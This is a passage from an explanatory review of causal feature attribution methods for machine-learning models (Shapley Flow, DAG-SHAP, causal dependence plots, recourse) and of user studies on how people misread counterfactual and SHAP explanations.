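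| Arrow | Score |
|---|---|
| Training to earnings | 1.6 |
| Noise to earnings | 0.4 |
| Earnings to the model's output | 2 |
| Training directly to the model's output | 0 |

The scores of the arrows into earnings add up to the score of the arrow out of it. A reader can see that the model uses only earnings and that most of this person's advantage in earnings comes from training. For models with interactions, the method switches on the arrows along one path after another and averages the results over many orders.

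One of their examples shows how misleading scores can be without a graph. The researchers used a model trained on a US health survey to predict the risk of death, and compared a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old. Age had a marginal score of 0.10 and an asymmetric score of 0.16, but its conditional score was −0.26, as if being older were protective. The 40-year-old's magnesium level suggested someone even older, so learning the true age lowered the expected risk.

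Shapley Flow requires the complete causal graph, including how each feature responds to its causes. Wang and colleagues drew the graph for the health survey themselves and call it an oversimplification. In their tests on linear models, the method recovered all direct and indirect effects without error. Those tests took the graph as given, so they don't show that anyone can supply the right one.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that the arrow scores don't yield feature scores that satisfy efficiency. In the example above, the arrows leaving training and earnings sum to 3.6, but the model's score is only 2 points above average. They also object that Shapley Flow ignores a mediator's own contribution. This second objection applies only to graphs without noise terms, and Wang and colleagues included noise terms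 in their experiments.

Sun and colleagues' method, DAG-SHAP, fixes the value that one arrow carries at a time, without changing the others. It must fix the arrows into a feature before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows, averaged over all permitted orders. In the earnings example, training gets 1.6 and earnings get 0.4, the same as with asymmetric values. The two methods differ when features interact, because in DAG-SHAP the direct effect of a cause can also come after that of its mediator, which gives the cause a share of their interaction.

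The researchers illustrate DAG-SHAP with an example where X₂ = X₁ + noise and the output is max(X₁, X₂), at X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2. They report scores of 3/2 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂, compared with causal Shapley values of 3/4 and 5/4, and argue that X₁ should rank first because it also affects X₂. But their calculation mixes two baselines, using zero noise for the starting output of 0 and the average noise of ½ in the next step. If the noise starts at 0 throughout, DAG-SHAP gives each feature a score of 1. That seems right, since X₁ supplies half of X₂ and the noise supplies the other half.

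DAG-SHAP needs a complete graph without loops, and hidden common causes would distort its results. Adding an arrow of zero strength also changes its scores, though less than it changes asymmetric values. In the test with two yes-or-no features, the DAG-SHAP scores change from −1/4 each to −1/6 and −1/3. Sun and colleagues show that only DAG-SHAP has all four properties they consider essential, but someone who cares more about stability under small changes to the graph might choose other properties.

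They do not present their scores as estimates of causal effects. In their example, a person has a body-mass index of 30 instead of 25 and sleeps five hours instead of seven. Average effects of 1 percentage point per unit of body-mass index and 2 points per lost hour of sleep would raise heart attack risk by 9 points, but the model predicts an 11-point increase because the two features interact. An attribution divides all 11 points between the features, say into 6.5 and 4.5. Neither share measures how much the risk would fall if the person slept longer.

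### When a model summary estimates a causal effect

A partial dependence plot shows a model's average output for each value of one feature, with the other features taken from the data. Each point on the curve is the marginal value function with one known feature. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observed that this is exactly the formula for back-door adjustment, Judea Pearl's method of calculating the effect of an action from ordinary observations:

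E[ Y | do(X = x) ] = Σ P(c) · E[ Y | X = x, C = c ]

The sum runs over all values c of the other features C. If the model's output f(x, c) equals the average outcome for people with those values, the right-hand side is the partial dependence of X.

The formula gives the causal effect if C satisfies the back-door criterion. This means that C contains no effects of X and blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Confounders create such paths, and including them in C usually blocks the paths.

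Suppose that half of a lender's customers have a steady job. Of those with a steady job, 80% have a professional qualification, compared with 20% of the others. The lender's model correctly gives these chances of repayment:

| | No steady job | Steady job |
|---|---|---|
| No qualification | 50% | 80% |
| Qualification | 60% | 90% |

Overall, 84% of customers with a qualification repay, compared with 56% of those without, a difference of 28 points. The partial dependence on the qualification is calculated with the same chance of a steady job for every customer, so it is 75% with a qualification and 65% without, a difference of 10 points.

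The same data, model and plot are compatible with two causal explanations. If people have qualifications because their employers paid for them, the steady job is a confounder and the qualification's true effect is 10 points. If people instead have steady jobs because they are qualified, the job is a mediator. The true effect is then 28 points, assuming no other confounders, and the 10 points are only the part that does not go through the job.

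*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) proves that partial dependence plots in general show only a feature's direct effect on the model's output. It proposes plots that use a causal model of the features to update the others when one changes. In its example, parental income P ranges from 0 to 1.5, school funding is about 2·P³, and graduates' salaries are about funding minus P². When P rises from 1 to 1.5, the direct effect lowers salaries by 1.25, but better-funded schools raise them by 4.75, for a net gain of 3.5.

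The same example shows that a flexible model can get the direct effect wrong. For a random forest trained on these data, partial dependence rises with parental income in places where the true direct effect falls. Income and funding are so closely related here that part of the effect of funding probably appears in the forest's predictions as an effect of income. The plot also depends on off-manifold inputs, such as rich parents with poorly funded schools.

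Zhao and Hastie therefore say that a causal interpretation requires a model that predicts well, some domain knowledge in the form of a causal diagram, and suitable visualisation tools. The diagram is usually the hardest to get. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) states the same back-door condition and notes that the causal model can be hard to identify in real applications.

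Random assignment removes the need to know the confounders. If a lender assigns loan lengths by lottery, no earlier characteristic of the borrower can affect who gets which length. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a randomly assigned feature is unrelated to the outcome if and only if it has no causal effect on it. They also assume that the recorded outcome is the one the assigned value produced, and their result covers only values the lottery can assign.

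Even an experiment can mislead if people misidentify what it changed. Raskutti and colleagues describe experiments in which biologists suppress one gene at a time and record how the others respond. Disturbing a cell can change its gene activity no matter which gene is targeted. A model may therefore seem to predict the effects of suppressing particular genes when it has only learned to tell disturbed cells from undisturbed ones.

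### Counterfactual explainability

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, want a global measure of how much each cause explains. They borrow the idea from twin studies. Imagine that every person has a twin with the same environment E but a new random draw of genes G′. If the twins' outcomes differ a lot, genes explain a lot:

explainability of G = Var( Y(G, E) − Y(G′, E) ) ÷ ( 2 · Var(Y) )

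To apply this to features that affect one another, the method redraws only the part of each feature that its causes don't determine. In the earnings model, training explains 64% of the variance in scores and the noise in earnings explains 36%. If one feature is a copy of another, the method gives the original all the credit. Gao and Zhao give the example of a television presenter who reads out a weather model's forecast. The two forecasts are identical, but only the weather model can predict the weather.

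These percentages can sum to more than 100% when causes interact. For example, if the outcome is the product of two independent factors, each either 1 or −1, each factor explains 100% of the variance, because redrawing either one makes the outcome completely unpredictable.

The method requires a causal graph, but the graph is usually not enough. Suppose half of people would have a steady job if everyone took a course, and half would if nobody took it. The course may affect nobody, or it may give a job to everyone who would otherwise lack one and make everyone else lose theirs. If half of people take the course, it explains 0% of the variation in jobs in the first case and 100% in the second. No experiment can tell these cases apart, because nobody can be observed both taking the course and not taking it.

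Gao and Zhao deal with this by assuming comonotonicity, which means roughly that someone who would rank high among people without the course would rank equally high if everyone took it. This gives a single answer, here 0%, but the data cannot confirm the assumption.

### Recourse through actions

Most counterfactual searches treat each feature as something a person can change separately. In 2020 Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera proposed searching instead for the easiest action that would lead the model to approve the person, taking into account how the action would change other features. Shmueli and colleagues cite Karimi's work when they warn that explanations of predictive models can recommend changes that have no causal effect.

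Suppose the earnings model must give a score of 3.6 for approval, and the applicant's training and earnings are both 1. We can work out the result of further training in three steps:

1. Infer the noise from the applicant's current values: 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2.
2. Set the training to its new value, 2.
3. Recalculate the earnings with the same noise: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.8.

The score is now 3.6 and the applicant gets the loan. An ordinary search would find the required earnings of 1.8 but would never return training, because editing that input doesn't change the score. Accounting for side effects can also rule out an action. A better-paid job raises income but resets the years with the current employer to zero, and a model that uses both features might still refuse the applicant.

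This advice is reliable only if the equations behind it are accurate. If training raised earnings by 0.5 instead of 0.8, the applicant's noise would be 0.5, the new earnings would be 1.5, and the score of 3.0 would be too low. Karimi and colleagues showed in a later paper that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, and proposed looking for actions that are likely to succeed.

An action can also win approval without making the applicant more able to repay. Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup distinguish between acceptance, a better decision from the model, and improvement, a better real outcome. They argue that recourse should recommend actions that lead to improvement. In the balance model, borrowing from a friend to raise the balance by 1 adds 2 points to the score but does not change expected repayment. Raising financial security by 1 increases expected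 repayment by 2.5 but adds only 1.6 points to the score. An applicant who cares only about approval would therefore prefer to borrow from the friend.

Such advice can also stop working once many people follow it. Suppose half of the applicants with a balance of 1 really have an average balance of 0 and borrowed the difference. The average outcome at a balance of 1 then falls from 2 to 1, and a retrained model would lower the score of everyone with that balance, including those who did not borrow. Recommending only actions that improve the outcome avoids this problem, but the lender must then know what causes repayment as well as how the features affect one another.

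### When a causal reading is justified

An explanation of a model supports a causal statement about the world under these conditions:

- The statement specifies whether the score or the real outcome would change. In the balance model, a higher balance changes only the score.
- For an effect on the score, someone knows which other features would respond to the action and by how much. Training has a marginal attribution of 0 in the earnings model but an effect of 1.6.
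- For an effect on the outcome, either chance determined the feature's value, or the model's other features satisfy the back-door criterion. The same 10-point difference was the whole effect of a qualification under one causal graph and only part of it under another.
- The model is accurate for all the combinations of features that the summary uses, including rare ones. The random forest got the direction of a direct effect wrong because two features were closely related.
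- The number describes the result of a specific change, not a share of the credit. Training's causal Shapley value was 0.8, half of its effect.
- For a statement about one person, there is also a justified assumption about how that person would respond. Even a perfect experiment could not show whether the course affected everyone or no one.

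## What people infer from explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have changed the decision, but the applicant usually has no causal graph to check it against. Finding out what people infer from such explanations requires experiments, which are fairly rare. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any user testing.

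### Beliefs about what raises a salary

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise an imaginary friend who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine features. Education and working in the public or private sector plausibly affect pay. A smart watch or an office plant has little to do with it. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts, frequent skiing and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The ninth was hours of sleep.

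The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. The control group considered the features without any mention of AI. The prediction group read that an AI system had used these features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The explanation group also read a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, using the same wording for every feature.

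For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would expect employees with the feature to earn more, which measures a belief about correlation. They also rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature to raise his salary, which is closer to a belief about causes. The table shows the p-values for the differences between groups. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

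| Groups compared | Expect higher pay | Recommend the action |
|---|---|---|
| Control and prediction | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Prediction and explanation | 0.36 | below 0.001 |
| Control and explanation | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

Hearing about the AI system made people expect a stronger link between the features and pay, and reading counterfactuals did not strengthen that expectation further. But only the group that read counterfactuals became more willing to recommend the actions for the seven less plausible features taken together. There was no reliable difference for education and sector, perhaps because the control group already rated them highly.

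The effect was small, with the groups accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.03). The paper shows the ratings only in charts. A recommendation is also an imperfect measure of causal belief. For some questions, participants had to assume that Tom had the money and time, so they could recommend a plant even if they had only a slim hope that it would help.

### Misreadings of a credit model

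People can also misunderstand what an explanation shows about the model. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The network used six features and was 73% accurate. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score of 31: SHAP values, a counterfactual found with Growing Spheres, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

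For each explanation, the researchers asked which features had the biggest impact, whether a certain value had helped or hurt, what would happen if a feature increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions. Participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed directly, but they rarely said that an answer was missing. Instead they worked one out from assumptions like these:

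| Explanation | Unsupported inference | Participants, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A contribution's sign and size show what raising the feature would do | 4 |
| SHAP | The signs show how to change the features to get a better score | 3 |
| Counterfactual | The features that change are the most important for the current score | 7 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the current value helped or hurt | 4 |
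| ICE | The steepness or shape of a curve shows how important the feature is | 9 |
| ICE | The position on the curve shows what the current value contributed | 6 |
| ICE | The same trends hold for other applicants | 9 |

One participant reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". By that reasoning, applicant 1 in the earlier lender example, whose loan amount and repayment both had negative contributions, should borrow more and repay more each month, which would lower the score further. This applicant would also be wrong to assume that the features in a counterfactual are the most important ones. A smaller loan and repayment would be enough for approval, but income contributed most to the low score.

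The ICE readings are less clearly wrong, because a steep curve does show that the score is sensitive to a feature, though not how much the feature contributed to the current score. Adding up the effects from several ICE curves works only if the features do not interact in the model, and in a neural network they may. Xuan and colleagues nevertheless treat this as a supported inference.

Nine interviews are enough to show that these errors occur and how people arrive at them, but not how common they are.

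### Analysts and eight versions of the Shapley value

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether clear explanations help professionals who review a model's output every day. The study had 37 participants, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. Five were professional fraud analysts, and nearly half of the participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. The cases came from a company's card payments and from four public datasets on maternal health, credit, home equity loans and incomes.

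For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, how it compared with other scores, and the data. In most cases they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers kept the layout the same while switching between eight value functions and a version without an explanation.

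The results are odds ratios, adjusted for differences between cases and participants. The ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation, and those for confidence and accuracy are relative to no explanation.

| What replaces the missing features | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Averages | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Values drawn evenly from a fixed range | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
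| Values from real cases (marginal) | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each value drawn separately ("joint-marginal") | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values from matching cases (conditional) | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values from counterfactuals | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Values from cases with certain model outputs | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest. It works like the marginal version but draws each missing feature from a different case, so it also ignores correlations among the missing features. An odds ratio of 1.52 corresponds to a rise in "clear" ratings from 50% to about 60%. Its lead over the marginal version is small enough to be due to chance, and the two versions give the same scores for linear models.

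Greater clarity did not reliably lead to better decisions. None of the eight versions changed accuracy by more than chance could explain, and none reliably sped up the slowest decisions. A useful effect is still possible, however. If people are right in 80% of cases without an explanation, the results are consistent with accuracy between about 77% and 87% with the joint-marginal version.

Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and average-based versions, but accuracy did not. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They inferred the risk from the gap between confidence and accuracy rather than from how often people followed a wrong score. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was far off, but they may have followed the score, or the same cases may have been hard for both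 them and the model.

The Shapley values were also estimates from neural networks trained to produce them quickly. The estimated top feature matched the one from a slower reference calculation in only 63% of cases for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version, compared with 80% to 90% for the others. The results for those two versions therefore partly reflect poor estimates. Standard technical measures of explanation quality did not help predict which explanations people would find clear. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were even associated with lower confidence.

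### Experiments in which explanations helped

Other experiments did find benefits. Warren and colleagues had 127 people use a simulated app that calculated whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. They then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

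In the first part, one group also read counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read "because" statements, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The third group saw only the app's answers. Over both parts, the counterfactual group was right in 63.6% of cases, the "because" group in 61.4% and the third group in 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual group and the third group was statistically reliable, and it was fewer than four correct answers out of 80. With practice, people got better at judging cases by gender or stomach fullness, but not by units, weight or time, whichever explanations they had read.

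People who read counterfactuals were also more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the app more than those who read "because" statements, but they were not reliably more satisfied or trusting than people who received no explanation. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated blood-sugar app, in which some explanations made people feel they understood the system better without helping them predict it. Participants tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

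Celar and Byrne (2023) ran four experiments with 731 people for *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. They used a similar alcohol app and an unfamiliar one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. In the first experiment, 177 people saw the app's decisions in 16 cases, each with either a counterfactual or a "because" statement. They rated how helpful each explanation was, then predicted the app's decisions for 16 new cases. The later experiments changed the task or the quality of the app.

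| Experiment | Task | App | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict the app's decision | correct | Counterfactuals seemed more helpful but did not improve accuracy more |
| 2 | Make one's own decision | correct | Counterfactuals improved accuracy more |
| 3a | Predict the app's decision | incorrect | Lower accuracy in the familiar domain than in the unfamiliar one |
| 3b | Make one's own decision | incorrect | Lower accuracy in the familiar domain than in the unfamiliar one |

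People were more accurate in the familiar domain when the app was correct. The reversal in experiment 3a makes sense because the app gave wrong answers, and someone who knows about alcohol will tend to expect the right ones.

Celar and Byrne think that counterfactuals carry richer information because people who read one imagine both what happened and the alternative. This could explain the better decisions in experiment 2, but not why predictions did not benefit in experiment 1. The experiments show that counterfactuals can be more useful than "because" statements, but they don't show how much either helps, because no group went without explanations.

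### Why the results differ

The tasks required different knowledge, and an explanation could supply only some of it.

| Study | What participants had to judge | What the explanation could tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | the app's decisions in new cases | which changes reverse the app's decision |
| Celar and Byrne, experiment 2 | whether a person or chemical was within the limit | the same, from an app that was right |
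| Tešić and Hahn | which actions would raise a salary | which changes reverse a prediction, but not what causes pay |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | whether a case was really a risk | how the score came about, but little about whether it was wrong |

In the alcohol experiments, treating a counterfactual as a statement about causes does no harm, because drinking fewer units lowers blood alcohol both in reality and in the app's formula. In the salary experiment, the same habit leads people to recommend an office plant as a way to raise a salary. The benefits in one study and the errors in the other may come from this same way of reading counterfactuals, which works only when the model's features are causes of the outcome rather than symptoms of it.

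The comparison groups differed too. In the audit, even people without an explanation had the model's score, so an explanation could improve decisions only by helping people use the score better, for instance by noticing when it was wrong. In the alcohol experiments, participants could not see the app's decision for the new cases, so anything they had learned about the app was useful.

None of these studies asked the same people both to predict a model's outputs and to give advice about the world. A study that did so, with a model that used both causes and symptoms, could show whether people who understand a model better also give worse advice.

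### Warnings about correlation

In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn tested whether a warning would help. They repeated the salary task with 271 people in six groups and showed the warning to half of the groups. For people who received counterfactuals, it said that AI systems learn correlations, that a feature correlated with higher pay need not cause it, and that the explanations were also about correlations. The warning appeared on its own page, and people saw a reminder before the questions.

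Without the warning, people who read counterfactuals were again more willing to recommend the actions than people who read only the prediction (Tešić and Hahn, p = 0.02). The warning lowered their recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of the prediction groups. It did not change how strongly they expected the features to go with higher pay, which is appropriate because the warning was only about causes.

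But the recommendations were still higher than in the control groups, which had heard nothing about AI (p = 0.002 or lower). Unlike in the first experiment, the prediction alone also made people more willing to recommend the actions, and the warning did not reliably reduce that effect (p = 0.39). The warning therefore removed the extra influence of the counterfactuals, but not the influence of learning that an AI system used the features.

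The conditions favoured the warning, because it described the exact error that the next questions measured. A general disclaimer in a lender's letter, read days before the applicant acts, may work less well.

### Stating what an explanation cannot show

Another possible remedy, giving people more explanations, did not reliably correct errors in Xuan and colleagues' interviews. Participants next saw all three explanations side by side, which together contained every answer they needed, but many kept relying on the one they found most intuitive. One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves, and took a similar ranking in the SHAP values as confirmation that this was a valid way to read the curves. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct the errors either, because it never told people why their first reading was unsupported.

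The researchers then built a chatbot that tells people when the current explanation cannot answer their question, and why. The full version, called Explanation Navigator, also shows an explanation that can answer it. In an online study, 316 people saw either SHAP values or ICE curves for the same credit model. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants.

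Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer to those six questions.

| Support beforehand | SHAP | ICE |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a brief description | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that states the limits and shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

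Stating the limits raised the share by 21 percentage points for SHAP and 18 for ICE, and adding a suitable explanation raised it by another 16 points for SHAP and 26 for ICE. Some people may have learned from the chatbot that "cannot tell" was often the right answer. That can't explain the whole effect, because accuracy on answerable questions also rose for SHAP, from 67.6% to about 80%.

Even with the full version, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong. People with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, so part of the gain may come from the extra time. No group in the online study received a suitable explanation without a statement of limits. The claim that both are necessary therefore rests on the nine interviews.

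Telling people what an explanation cannot show may also make it seem less detailed. People who saw SHAP values and whose chatbot told them only what these values could not show rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. Adding a suitable explanation removed this difference. The study tested whether people understood the explanations, but not whether they made better decisions with them.

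### Explanation cards

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that providers should prevent misreadings from the start, whereas a chatbot corrects them after someone asks. An explanation card is a text or chart that accompanies an explanation and shows which conclusions hold for the particular model and case. To produce one, the provider has to run extra analyses of the model and can then enter the results in a template.

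Their first example is a refused loan, for which the model is a decision tree trained on German credit data. The counterfactual tells the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. An applicant might assume that saving more would also work, that the advice will still hold if other circumstances change, and that it applies to similar people. For complicated models, each of these assumptions can be false. The card therefore adds four pieces of information:

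- Any amount above 100 marks is also enough, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- A change of job or in the number of dependants may alter the decision.
- Similar applicants younger than 26.5 would receive the same advice.

In the second example, a doctor uses SHAP to understand a model that predicts heart disease risk. A chart shows the SHAP value of age for the patient and 50 similar patients. If these values rise with age, the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. In one of the researchers' examples, the opposite was true, because changing age also changed the SHAP values of other features. The card adds two lines marking the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when only age varies for patients in this region. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should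 not use the chart to predict the model's response.

This addresses one of the errors from the interviews, where four of the nine participants read SHAP values as showing what would happen if a feature increased. The loan card does less about the most common misreading of counterfactuals. It begins by giving the applicant's lack of savings as the reason for the refusal, which may lead people to see savings as the most important feature. The condition about the checking account is true of the model, but some readers may conclude that having such an account makes people less creditworthy, much as participants in the salary experiment came to recommend office plants.

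Günther and colleagues leave testing the cards with users to future work. Their calculations can show that a card's statements are true of the model, but not that an applicant or a doctor will understand them. They also identified the misreadings by reasoning about what people would naturally assume. A test could give some people an explanation alone and others the same explanation with a card. It could also include questions that neither group can answer from what it was given, as Xuan and colleagues did.
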